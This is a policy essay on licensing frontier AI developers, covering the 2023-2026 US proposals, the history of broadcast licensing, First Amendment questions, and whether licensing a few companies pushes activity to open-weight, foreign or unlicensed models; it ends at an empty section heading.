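# Licensing only some AI providers: displacement to open, foreign and unlicensed developers

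## What a licence is and who would need one to build frontier AI

AI licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended it to the US Senate in May 2023, and on 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would make it federal law. Most versions would cover a handful of large developers. Smaller companies, developers abroad and people who publish models for anyone to download would mostly fall outside the requirement, some because legislators want to exempt them and some because the licensing authority could not easily enforce the rules against them.

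A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity, and that an authority can refuse, limit by conditions or withdraw. Doctors need one to practise, and banks need one to take deposits. The activity is illegal without a licence, so a doctor who practises without one commits an offence even if every patient recovers. The applicant also bears the loss from any delay. An authority with doubts about a new bank can wait for better evidence while the bank earns nothing.

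### Registration, disclosure, certification and liability

In political argument, people often use "licensing" for other kinds of regulation too. The lightest is registration, in which a company tells an authority that it exists and what it is doing, and the authority adds it to a list. The authority then knows whom to contact when something goes wrong, but it cannot refuse a company that fills in the form correctly.

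Under a disclosure duty, a company must publish or report facts about its work. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois take this approach. They centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits the most serious risks), according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A developer under a pure disclosure duty can truthfully report a worrying test result and still release the model the same day.

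Product certification applies to a product, not to the firm that makes it. Aviation regulators certify types of aircraft, for example, and laboratories certify toasters. Where the law also forbids the sale of uncertified products, certification is very close to a licence for release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something of this kind for AI in September 2025. Under their bill, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), an advanced system could not enter interstate or foreign commerce until it met safety criteria that the Department of Energy would administer. The tests would include red-teaming, in which evaluators attack a model to find its weaknesses. A licensing authority can also assess the developer itself, such as how well it guards its computers or whether it kept its earlier promises.

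Under liability, a developer needs no permission to build a model but may have to pay if the model injures someone, and that prospect is supposed to make the developer careful. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue over such injuries. Liability depends on the victim being able to identify a defendant who has money and whom a court can reach. It is weakest for the catastrophes that advocates of licensing have most in mind, because no company could pay for them.

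The stronger one of these instruments is, the more a company gains by escaping it, and the more it matters who is outside it. Avoiding a licence may save a company months of lost sales, or the whole product, whereas avoiding a register saves it some paperwork.

### Training, releasing, hosting and using a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so a model can lose that status within a year. Legislators often identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer knows that figure in advance, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot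 AI, as frontier developers.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and anyone with those numbers and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can post a corrected version but cannot recall or disable the copies already downloaded.

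A model host is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. Open weights let companies host models that others trained, so a customer in Ohio can use a model trained in Beijing through an American host without dealing with the Chinese developer.

A licence can attach to any of four activities, and the choice decides much of what it can accomplish.

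- **Training.** The authority acts before the model exists. It has no finished model to test and must judge the developer and its plans, but it can also address dangers that arise before any release, such as theft of the weights or misbehaviour inside the developer's own systems.
- **Releasing.** The authority can test a finished model. For an open-weight model this is the last point at which a refusal has much effect.
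- **Hosting.** The authority can reach companies on its own territory that serve foreign models. It does not reach a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home.
- **Using.** The authority can confine a risky application, in a biology laboratory for instance, to people with suitable training. Extended to ordinary use, the same approach would require permission for millions of people.

Computer chips are a further point of control, upstream of all four. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum on what the US government could do without new legislation, divides a full licensing regime into hardware, the creation of models and their dissemination. It concludes that existing statutes could supply parts of such a regime but not the whole. It also finds that the large US licensing system for exports can cover software but generally exempts software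 that its makers have published without restrictions on further distribution. The government's most developed licensing system therefore applies more readily to a developer that keeps its weights private than to one that publishes them openly.

### The proposal from 2023 to 2026

Altman made the best-known proposal for AI licensing on 16 May 2023, in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He suggested that Congress create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke the licences of developers that failed to meet safety standards. In the same testimony, he said that new rules should not slow down smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale.

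In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out a case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in service, and that models spread. They proposed that regulators set safety standards, that developers register and report, and that some mechanism secure compliance, such as licensing or enforcement powers for a supervisory agency. If models spread, a licence that binds only the original developer does little about copies already in other hands.

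President Biden required disclosure through an executive order in October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of red-teaming. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 would have created a testing programme and required a recommendation to Congress within 360 days on permanent oversight. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, that recommendation could include licensing and certification.

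Anthropic changed the politics in April 2026 when it announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software alarmed the government. By early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let Commerce Department staff test new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements.

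### Voluntary rules with something behind them

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether its model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

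The United States has no formal AI licence, but critics say it has one in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

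The argument holds up fairly well against the definition of a licence, because officials attached conditions to one company's release and in effect withdrew another's. OpenAI's statement is the strongest evidence, since the company had no obvious reason to invent a restriction on its own product. Still, the evidence covers only two companies over a few weeks, and it lacks features that a licence normally has, namely a legal duty to apply, criteria that applicants can read and decisions that courts can review. The think tank objects mainly to those gaps. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

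Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the framework. The administration finished it in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under any voluntary scheme, major developers may decline to take part and the criteria may be too narrow to catch every model that matters.

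The White House added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

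In early December the White House task force on AI added a deadline to the accord, giving developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise to the president but violates no statute. After the summer's events, that may be enough incentive for the six signatories to comply, but it gives no incentive to developers that never signed.

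### The three bills

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, which would be strong regulation but would not necessarily involve a licence. Of the three main bills before Congress in early December, only Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence.

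| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Trahan |
| Status, early December 2026 | New Senate bill | Discussion draft | Revised House bill |
| Approval before release | Required | No licence as such, but models must meet federal standards | Not required |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
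| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. In practice, they differ when the regulator does nothing. A developer would have to wait for an answer under MONITOR, but under the other two, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, a release could go ahead unless the government stepped in to stop it.

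Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI draft, not MONITOR, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained in capability, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The sponsors' earlier outline also includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

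The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its duties would have risen with a developer's size and covered publishing descriptions of models, preparing risk-management plans, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on that version, called it "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. It would also have overridden some state laws. Lori Trahan's revision drops that provision, and Obernolte has not sponsored it.

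None of these proposals is law. A separate group of senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating its own bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. No text was public when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It is also uncertain how independent a regulator in the Commerce Department would be. Staff at the department's existing AI centre have had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

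Each bill has its own threshold for the developers it covers, but the sponsors have much the same companies in mind. Representative Scott Franklin praised the July FRONTIER Act for concentrating on a "handful of companies". The Senate negotiators' bill would apply to the most advanced models, and the American companies named as having them are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Schiff's September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for independent monitors to be "a requirement of all companies". Even an American statute written to cover all companies could have little hold over a laboratory in Beijing, or over weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. If a licence delays or restricts the products of the companies it reaches, their customers can turn to other developers' models, and so can anyone with a dangerous use in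 mind.

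## How broadcast licensing lost its reach, and what that says about AI

The United States has licensed broadcasters for almost a century, attaching duties to the licence such as offering rival candidates equal time. Most of the audience now uses cable, satellite and internet services, which carry few or none of those duties. Opponents of AI licensing cite this history as a warning, and it does show that a regulator can keep full control of its licensees while they shrink to a small part of the market. It is less clear whether the licence itself drove the audience away, and how far the warning applies to AI depends partly on that.

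### A licence to use scarce airwaves

Before 1927 the government had to give a radio licence to almost anyone who asked. The Radio Act of 1912 put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of licences, but in 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary could not hold a station to a particular frequency. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next few months. Many stations switched to whatever frequency they liked or raised their power, and in some cities listeners could hear little but interference.

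Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to assign frequencies and refuse licences. A licence lasted up to three years and gave its holder no ownership of the frequency. The commission could grant one only if doing so served the public interest, convenience or necessity, a phrase that Congress did not define. The Act also contained the first equal-time rule, which required a station that let one candidate for office use its airwaves to offer the others the same opportunity. In 1934 Congress transferred the system to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still runs it.

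The undefined phrase gave the regulator wide discretion. Congress had forbidden it to censor programmes, and in *NBC v. United States* (1943) the Supreme Court held that it could not choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views. But the Court also held that the regulator could consider stations' programming as well as their engineering. Speta describes both holdings in *The FCC Lacks Authority to Punish Broadcasters for Their Viewpoints* and concludes that the FCC's powers over content are narrow. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, administrations from Franklin Roosevelt's to Donald Trump's have nonetheless used the standard against their critics.

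The Court justified this by spectrum scarcity: more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies available. It made the argument most fully in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in 1949, required stations to cover public issues and air contrasting views on them. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a talk in which a preacher attacked a journalist, Fred Cook. The FCC told the station to give Cook time to reply, and the station refused on First Amendment grounds.

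The Court sided with the FCC. It reasoned that the government has to turn away most would-be broadcasters so that anyone can be heard clearly, and that those it turns away have as much right to speak as those it licenses. A licensee therefore holds its frequency partly on behalf of everyone else, and the government can make it share the frequency with them. Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers, which needed no licence or frequency.

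Besides supporting the constitutional argument for licensing, scarcity gave the licence its practical force. A station that lost its licence in 1969 had no other way to reach the homes around it, so the FCC could get licensees to do much of what it wanted by threatening to take their licences away, though it seldom did so.

### Services outside the broadcast rules

Cable television began in the late 1940s as a way to bring distant stations to towns with poor reception. The FCC at first restricted it, partly to protect local broadcasters. Rules adopted in 1966 limited the distant stations a cable system could carry in large cities, but the FCC had dropped most of those limits by 1980. By then Home Box Office was sending films to cable systems by satellite, and CNN was starting up as an all-news channel.

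None of these channels needed a broadcast licence. Congress did extend a few duties to them, such as the equal-time rule, which covers satellite television and programmes that cable operators originate themselves. But the FCC's ban on indecent daytime programmes did not apply to subscription services, and the Supreme Court declined to apply the constitutional theory of *Red Lion* to cable in 1994 and to the internet in 1997, because neither had a comparable shortage of capacity.

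Digital technology then blurred the boundary between broadcasting and other services for viewers. Telephone, cable and broadcasting had each used a separate network with its own rules, but once everything travelled as bits, "the network no longer determined the service", as Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) puts it. A CBS station and YouTube now appear side by side on a television's menu, but only the CBS station has to offer equal time to political candidates.

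Meanwhile, the FCC loosened its rules for broadcasters. In 1985 it concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the discussion it was meant to promote, because stations could avoid demands for reply time by avoiding controversial subjects. Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into statute, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in August 1987. In 1996 Congress ended the hearings in which a station renewing its license had to show it would serve the public better than any rival applicant. The equal-time and indecency rules survived, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

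Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, publishes a monthly breakdown of viewing on American television sets. Fortune (2025) reported that streaming first passed broadcast and cable combined in May 2025, by a fraction of a percentage point. In August 2026, streaming accounted for 49.6% of viewing time, according to *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). YouTube alone had nearly as much viewing time as all broadcast stations combined. Figures for earlier months come from Fortune, PPC Land (2026) and Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026).

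| Share of US television viewing | June 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 46.0% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Cable | 23.4% | 20.4% | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| Broadcast | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 17.5% |
| Other (games, discs, unmeasured sources) | 12.1% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 14.0% |

The categories match the legal ones fairly well. Nielsen's *The Gauge* counts a person who watches a CBS station live through an app such as YouTube TV as a broadcast viewer, so swapping an aerial for an app does not register as a move to streaming. The figures leave out phones and laptops, where broadcasters are presumably weaker still. They are also shares, which can mislead. Time spent on streaming fell by 3.2% in August, as Rijo points out, and its share rose only because total television viewing fell by more.

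### Howard Stern and Stephen Colbert

Some programmes did move because of the rules. Howard Stern, one of the most popular radio hosts in the United States, specialised in sexual humour, which FCC rules restrict between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. His employer, Infinity Broadcasting, paid about $1.7 million in 1995 to settle a series of indecency cases. In April 2004 the FCC proposed to fine another company, Clear Channel, $495,000 over a single Stern programme, and Clear Channel dropped the show from the six of its stations that carried it. That October Stern signed with Sirius, a satellite radio company, where his new show began in January 2006.

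Stern was still on a licensed service, since Sirius needed an FCC licence for its frequencies, but the FCC did not apply its indecency rules to subscription services. Sirius had fewer than a million subscribers when it announced its deal with Stern and about six million by the end of 2006.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the FCC. Stern blamed the regulator, but Sirius had also offered him a five-year deal that press reports valued at $500 million. Most of his audience did not follow him, at least at first. Press estimates had put his weekly broadcast audience at around 12 million, twice Sirius's total number of subscribers at the end of 2006.

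Stephen Colbert's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, is a clearer example because the same show had a licensed outlet and an unlicensed one. The equal-time rule exempts genuine news programmes, and talk shows had long assumed that their interviews qualified. On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told broadcasters that talk shows did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Cracks Down on Talk Shows Hosting Partisan Candidates* (2026). On 16 February Colbert told viewers that CBS would not let *The Late Show* broadcast the interview, and it went out on YouTube.

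CBS disputes part of this, saying in a statement printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it did not prohibit the interview. According to CBS, its lawyers warned that the broadcast could trigger equal time for two other candidates and suggested ways to provide it, but the show chose YouTube instead. Colbert insisted that the lawyers had forbidden the broadcast outright, according to JURIST's *TV network censors political interview over federal broadcasting rule*. On either account, the interview stayed off the air because of a rule that binds CBS stations but not YouTube.

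By Wednesday morning, the YouTube interview with Talarico had more than five million views, roughly double the show's nightly audience on CBS, according to *Colbert’s CBS protest on YouTube viewed over 5 million times* (Bauder, 2026). JURIST later put the figure above eight million. The comparison somewhat overstates YouTube's advantage, since people anywhere in the world could watch for as long as the video stayed up, and the dispute gave it publicity. *The Late Show* also put many of its interviews online anyway. Still, if the aim was to give Talarico's opponents a comparable hearing, the rule failed, because he reached a larger audience and they were entitled to nothing in return.

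Broadcasters have good reason to avoid the rule. Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* explains that inviting one candidate could give all the others a claim to airtime. ABC, which is fighting the FCC over its daytime talk show *The View*, cites a California primary for governor with more than 60 candidates on the ballot. In May, ABC asked for a ruling that *The View* is exempt, and the FCC (2026) invited public comment on the request.

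*The View* has cut its bookings of candidates since February, according to *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026). Some of the candidates it didn't book may have appeared on podcasts instead, and others may have reached fewer people. A rule that reduces an activity among licensees can push it elsewhere or stop it, and a regulator who looks only at the licensees will not know which has happened.

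### Offshore radio and citizens band

Stern and Colbert went to lawful competitors. In two other cases, large numbers of people used the airwaves with no licence at all.

In 1964 the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio in Britain and played little pop music. That Easter, Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop records from a ship anchored off the east coast, just outside territorial waters, where British licensing law did not apply. Others copied it, and by 1967 about ten stations were broadcasting to millions of listeners from ships and abandoned sea forts.

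The government could not easily board a foreign ship in international waters, so it targeted the people on shore. The Marine Broadcasting (Offences) Act, in force from August 1967, made it a crime for British subjects to work for an offshore station, supply it or advertise on it. Most of the stations closed by the day the law took effect. Radio Caroline kept broadcasting until March 1968, when a Dutch supply company towed its ships away over unpaid bills. By then the BBC had opened its own pop station, Radio 1, and hired several of the pirates' presenters. The ban worked quickly, but the launch of a legal substitute within weeks helped, and nobody can say how listeners would have behaved without one.

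The FCC handled citizens band radio differently. Citizens band is a set of short-range channels for private conversation, and for years each user needed an individual licence. In the mid-1970s truck drivers began using it to warn each other about police speed traps and to find fuel during shortages, and millions of motorists followed. The FCC received hundreds of thousands of licence applications a month, and many users never applied. It cut the fee, then abolished it, and in 1983 stopped issuing individual licences.

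The FCC still regulates the band. Anyone may now use it, but only with a type of radio that the FCC has certified, and within power limits. The FCC lost control of millions of users but kept a fair degree of control over a small number of manufacturers. Britain's law similarly reached the ships through their advertisers and suppliers. Both cases suggest that a government can keep some control despite widespread unlicensed use, provided that the users depend on somebody it can find.

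### Extending the rules, relaxing them or leaving the gap

European governments have mostly tried to bring the new services under the old rules. The EU's audiovisual directive began in 1989 as a law on television channels. The EU extended it to on-demand services in 2007 and to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube in 2018. It places lighter duties on the platforms, which do not choose most of what they carry. The country where a company is established generally regulates it, so a service can have viewers in all 27 EU countries and one main regulator.

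Britain's Media Act 2024 goes further by letting the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, write a standards code for the largest on-demand services, including some based abroad. Netflix previously answered to a Dutch regulator for its British service. This approach depends on foreign companies wanting British customers enough to comply. It also covers only the services that ministers designate, so small ones remain outside.

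The United States relaxed the fairness doctrine and its citizens band rules, but its equal-time and indecency rules still left a regulatory asymmetry, meaning different legal duties for providers whose products serve the same purpose. Such an asymmetry can be tolerable where the duty is light. Most broadcasters had lived with equal time for years, largely because talk shows believed they were exempt. Interviews started to move to outlets the rule didn't cover only when the FCC narrowed the exemption.

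Jamison's *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission* argues for relaxing regulation much further. Jamison writes that technology made it impossible to define a lasting market to regulate, and that regulation stayed largely in place until competition made it unworkable. Jamison would abolish the FCC and give its necessary functions, such as managing the spectrum, to other agencies. This is reasonable for rules meant to produce varied opinions, because abundant competition produces them too. The argument applies poorly to safety rules, because competition can't replace a test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon. The existence of an untested competitor is also a poor reason to stop testing the others.

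### How much of the shift the licence caused

The strongest evidence against blaming licensing for broadcast's decline is that cable, which is free of most broadcast content duties, declined faster. According to PPC Land's figures, cable's share of viewing fell by 3.7 percentage points between May 2025 and May 2026, while broadcast's fell by 0.9. Relative to their starting shares, cable's loss was about three times as large. If viewers had been leaving broadcast because of the effects of regulation, some of them should have moved to cable.

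The timing does not fit either, because broadcasters' audience kept shrinking after 1987 even as their duties grew lighter. In the short run, programmes affect viewing far more than rules do. Broadcast viewing fell 14% from July to August 2026 without any regulatory action, because the football World Cup had ended.

Streaming attracts viewers for reasons that have nothing to do with the FCC. It offers far more choice, at any hour, and is cheaper than a cable package, although price cannot explain why people left broadcast television, which is free. News audiences are shifting in the same way, and the Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026) links this to changes in technology and audience habits.

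Some evidence points the other way. Political talk radio spread quickly after the FCC dropped the fairness doctrine, which suggests the doctrine had been suppressing it. But music was moving from AM to FM in the same years, and AM stations needed other programming. Subscription channels also drew viewers partly with language, sex and violence that broadcasters could not have aired, though Nielsen's audience shares cannot separate that appeal from everything else subscribers were paying for.

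Licence duties seem to have been a minor cause of the audience's move but an important reason certain programmes went where they did. This makes broadcasting a weaker example of displacement, meaning activity that moves because of a rule and would not have moved otherwise. The whole fall in broadcasting's share is therefore not a measure of the rule's leakage rate, which is the rise in uncovered activity divided by the fall in covered activity that the rule caused.

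Broadcasting is a better example of a licence losing reach to new technology than of rules causing displacement. The FCC lost most of its reach because other people invented better services, and it would probably have lost much of it even without content rules. An AI licence could also cover a smaller share of what people use each year if businesses adopt open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, even though the licence displaced nobody. Lighter duties on licensees would do little to reverse this decline.

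### Scarcity and the First Amendment

Supporters of an AI licence cannot rely on the legal argument from *Red Lion*. The government does not allot frequencies to AI developers, and one company's model does not interfere with another's. Advanced chips are scarce, and Brookings describes chips and cloud computing as layers where a few companies could block everyone else. But this is ordinary economic scarcity. In the Florida newspaper case, supporters of the law argued that the cost of starting a paper had left most cities with very few, and the Court struck the law down anyway.

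*Red Lion* may not last much longer even for broadcasting. In comments to the FCC on *The View*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says the scarcity cases are wrong and ready to be overruled (*Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026)). The broadcasters' trade association, NAB, says in its *July 2026 Equal Opportunities Reply Comments* (2026) that *Red Lion* rests on facts that no longer exist. NAB has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine* (2025) also finds the scarcity rationale obsolete, and Speta notes that the Court has pointedly declined to reaffirm these precedents.

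An AI licence would therefore need another legal footing. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that it has one. They start with a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein objected to needing an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The courts treated the program's source code as protected expression because programmers write and read such code to exchange ideas. An appeals court distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to object code, because no human can read trillions of parameters as an expression of ideas, and training algorithms to Snuffle's source code. The First Amendment would then probably protect the algorithms but not the weights.

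If a court disagreed about the weights, the government would have to defend the licence as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Courts nearly always reject direct bans on publication, but they have been more willing to accept administrative permission schemes with procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licence for releasing models on that basis. The classic safeguards come from a 1965 film censorship case, in which the Supreme Court required a short deadline, prompt court review and that the censor bear the burden of proof. A statutory licence with these safeguards might be easier to defend than the informal restrictions of summer 2026.

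This is a plausible reading of unsettled law by two people who favour restricting dangerous models. The Bernstein decision binds no other court, and a judge could well find that a language model's function cannot be separated from expression. The condition's purpose would also matter. Requiring a model to refuse to help with nerve agents is much easier to justify than regulating what it tells users about the president, because courts treat punishing a viewpoint as almost automatically unconstitutional.

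Under Mark and Scher's distinction, the government could require permission to release a finished model, but it would have great difficulty stopping a researcher from publishing the techniques for training one. This is a problem for a partial licence, because developers it does not cover could read the published techniques.

### Tom Wheeler's "pirate AI"

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, compared AI licensing with radio licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a response to Sam Altman's 2023 licensing proposal. The FCC oversees more than three million licences, and in Wheeler's experience they had come to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. Broadcasters had eroded the duties that came with a licence while keeping its protection against competitors.

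Pirate radio equipment is cheap. Wheeler's FCC once closed down a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. Unlicensed stations are weaker than licensed ones, but they reach a neighbourhood and interfere with lawful signals. Wheeler expected the same of AI. People who could not or would not get a licence would take a free open model and alter it as they pleased. These models would be less powerful than the licensed ones but good enough for many purposes, including fraud. Licensing only the largest developers would therefore leave "a huge hole" in the protection.

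Wheeler's article still calls for government regulation of AI, through a new federal agency whose standards of behaviour would apply to everyone who offers AI, licensed or not. The model is the FCC's certification of devices that emit radio signals. These devices, including the Tickle Me Elmo doll, had to meet limits on their effects regardless of who made them.

Pirate radio is an odd example to choose, because licensing has survived it rather well. The FCC uses vehicles with direction-finding equipment to locate transmitters, then shuts them down. Wheeler mentions five closures in Florida within a few weeks. Since 2020 the FCC has also been able to seek fines of up to $2 million, and it can pursue landlords who knowingly let a pirate use their property. Pirate stations still exist, but licensed stations dominate radio. If unlicensed AI were like unlicensed radio, licensing the large developers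 would achieve most of what supporters hope.

Unlicensed AI would be much harder to police than unlicensed radio. A radio station has to transmit, and its signal leads back to the transmitter, but someone running a downloaded model at home gives off no comparable signal. When the FCC seizes a transmitter, that station goes off the air, whereas seizing one copy of a model's weights leaves every other copy working. The British method would also be weaker here. It worked on offshore stations because they relied on the shore for fuel, food and steady advertising income, and a person with a copy of the weights needs only a computer and electricity. Very large models do need expensive hardware, which most people rent, so the authorities could approach the suppliers, but smaller models can run on equipment that people already own.

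Wheeler's standards for everyone would have the same problem. They would bind any company that offers a service openly, which is an improvement on licensing only a few giants, but a criminal with an altered model would ignore them as readily as a licence. The FCC, by contrast, could at least stop an uncertified toy from reaching the shops.

The two markets also differ in how much harm unlicensed activity can do. The power of a pirate station's transmitter limits its interference, so a regulator who keeps most broadcasting within the rules has dealt with most of the interference. Market share was therefore a sensible measure for the FCC to watch, but an AI regulator who relied on it could overestimate or underestimate the danger. If only the most capable models can give serious help with an attack on a power grid, licensing could still cover nearly all of that danger after half the public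 had switched to small unlicensed models for writing emails. If a capable open model exists, an attacker could use it even while licensed companies kept 99% of their customers.

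## What displacement is and when it defeats a licence

Displacement is activity that moves elsewhere because of the licence. It defeats the licence only if it adds more risk at providers that need no licence than the licence removes at those that do. Licensed companies can also lose customers for reasons unrelated to the licence, as broadcasters did, and the customers who leave may not be the dangerous ones.

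### Separating displacement from other changes

Suppose that in the year before a licence, covered providers answer 90 million requests for help with computer security and uncovered providers answer 30 million. A year later, covered providers answer 80 million and uncovered providers 60 million. Suppose also that the market was growing, and that without the licence covered providers would have reached 100 million requests and uncovered providers 50 million. The licence then reduced requests to covered providers by 20 million. Of these, 10 million moved to uncovered providers, and the other 10 million were never made because people gave up. The leakage rate is therefore 0.5. A simple before-and-after comparison ignores the market's growth and gives a rate of 3, because uncovered providers gained 30 million requests while covered providers lost 10 million.

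Economists who study pollution use the same kind of comparison. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie 2007) defines leakage as the emissions of exempt firms under a partial rule, minus what those firms would have emitted with no rule. Nobody can observe what they would have emitted without the rule, so any leakage rate is only as accurate as the estimate of that amount.

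Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open-weight AI, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. No American licence drove customers to them. If a company picks a Chinese model next year because it is cheap, that will not be displacement either.

Evasion differs from displacement because it breaks the rule. If a covered developer hides a training run from the regulator, the regulator can respond with enforcement, but it has no offence to punish when a customer moves to a lawful competitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past US export controls as support for a pattern of displacement. But the smugglers were violating the controls, so the case mostly shows that enforcement was weak.

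Displacement can also be real but too scattered to detect. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* quotes the criminologist Ken Pease, who imagined burglars responding to better locks by turning to robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing. Even if every one of them did so, the effect would be indistinguishable from normal variation in crime rates. People who left one licensed AI service for dozens of downloaded models would be just as hard to count.

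### The four premises

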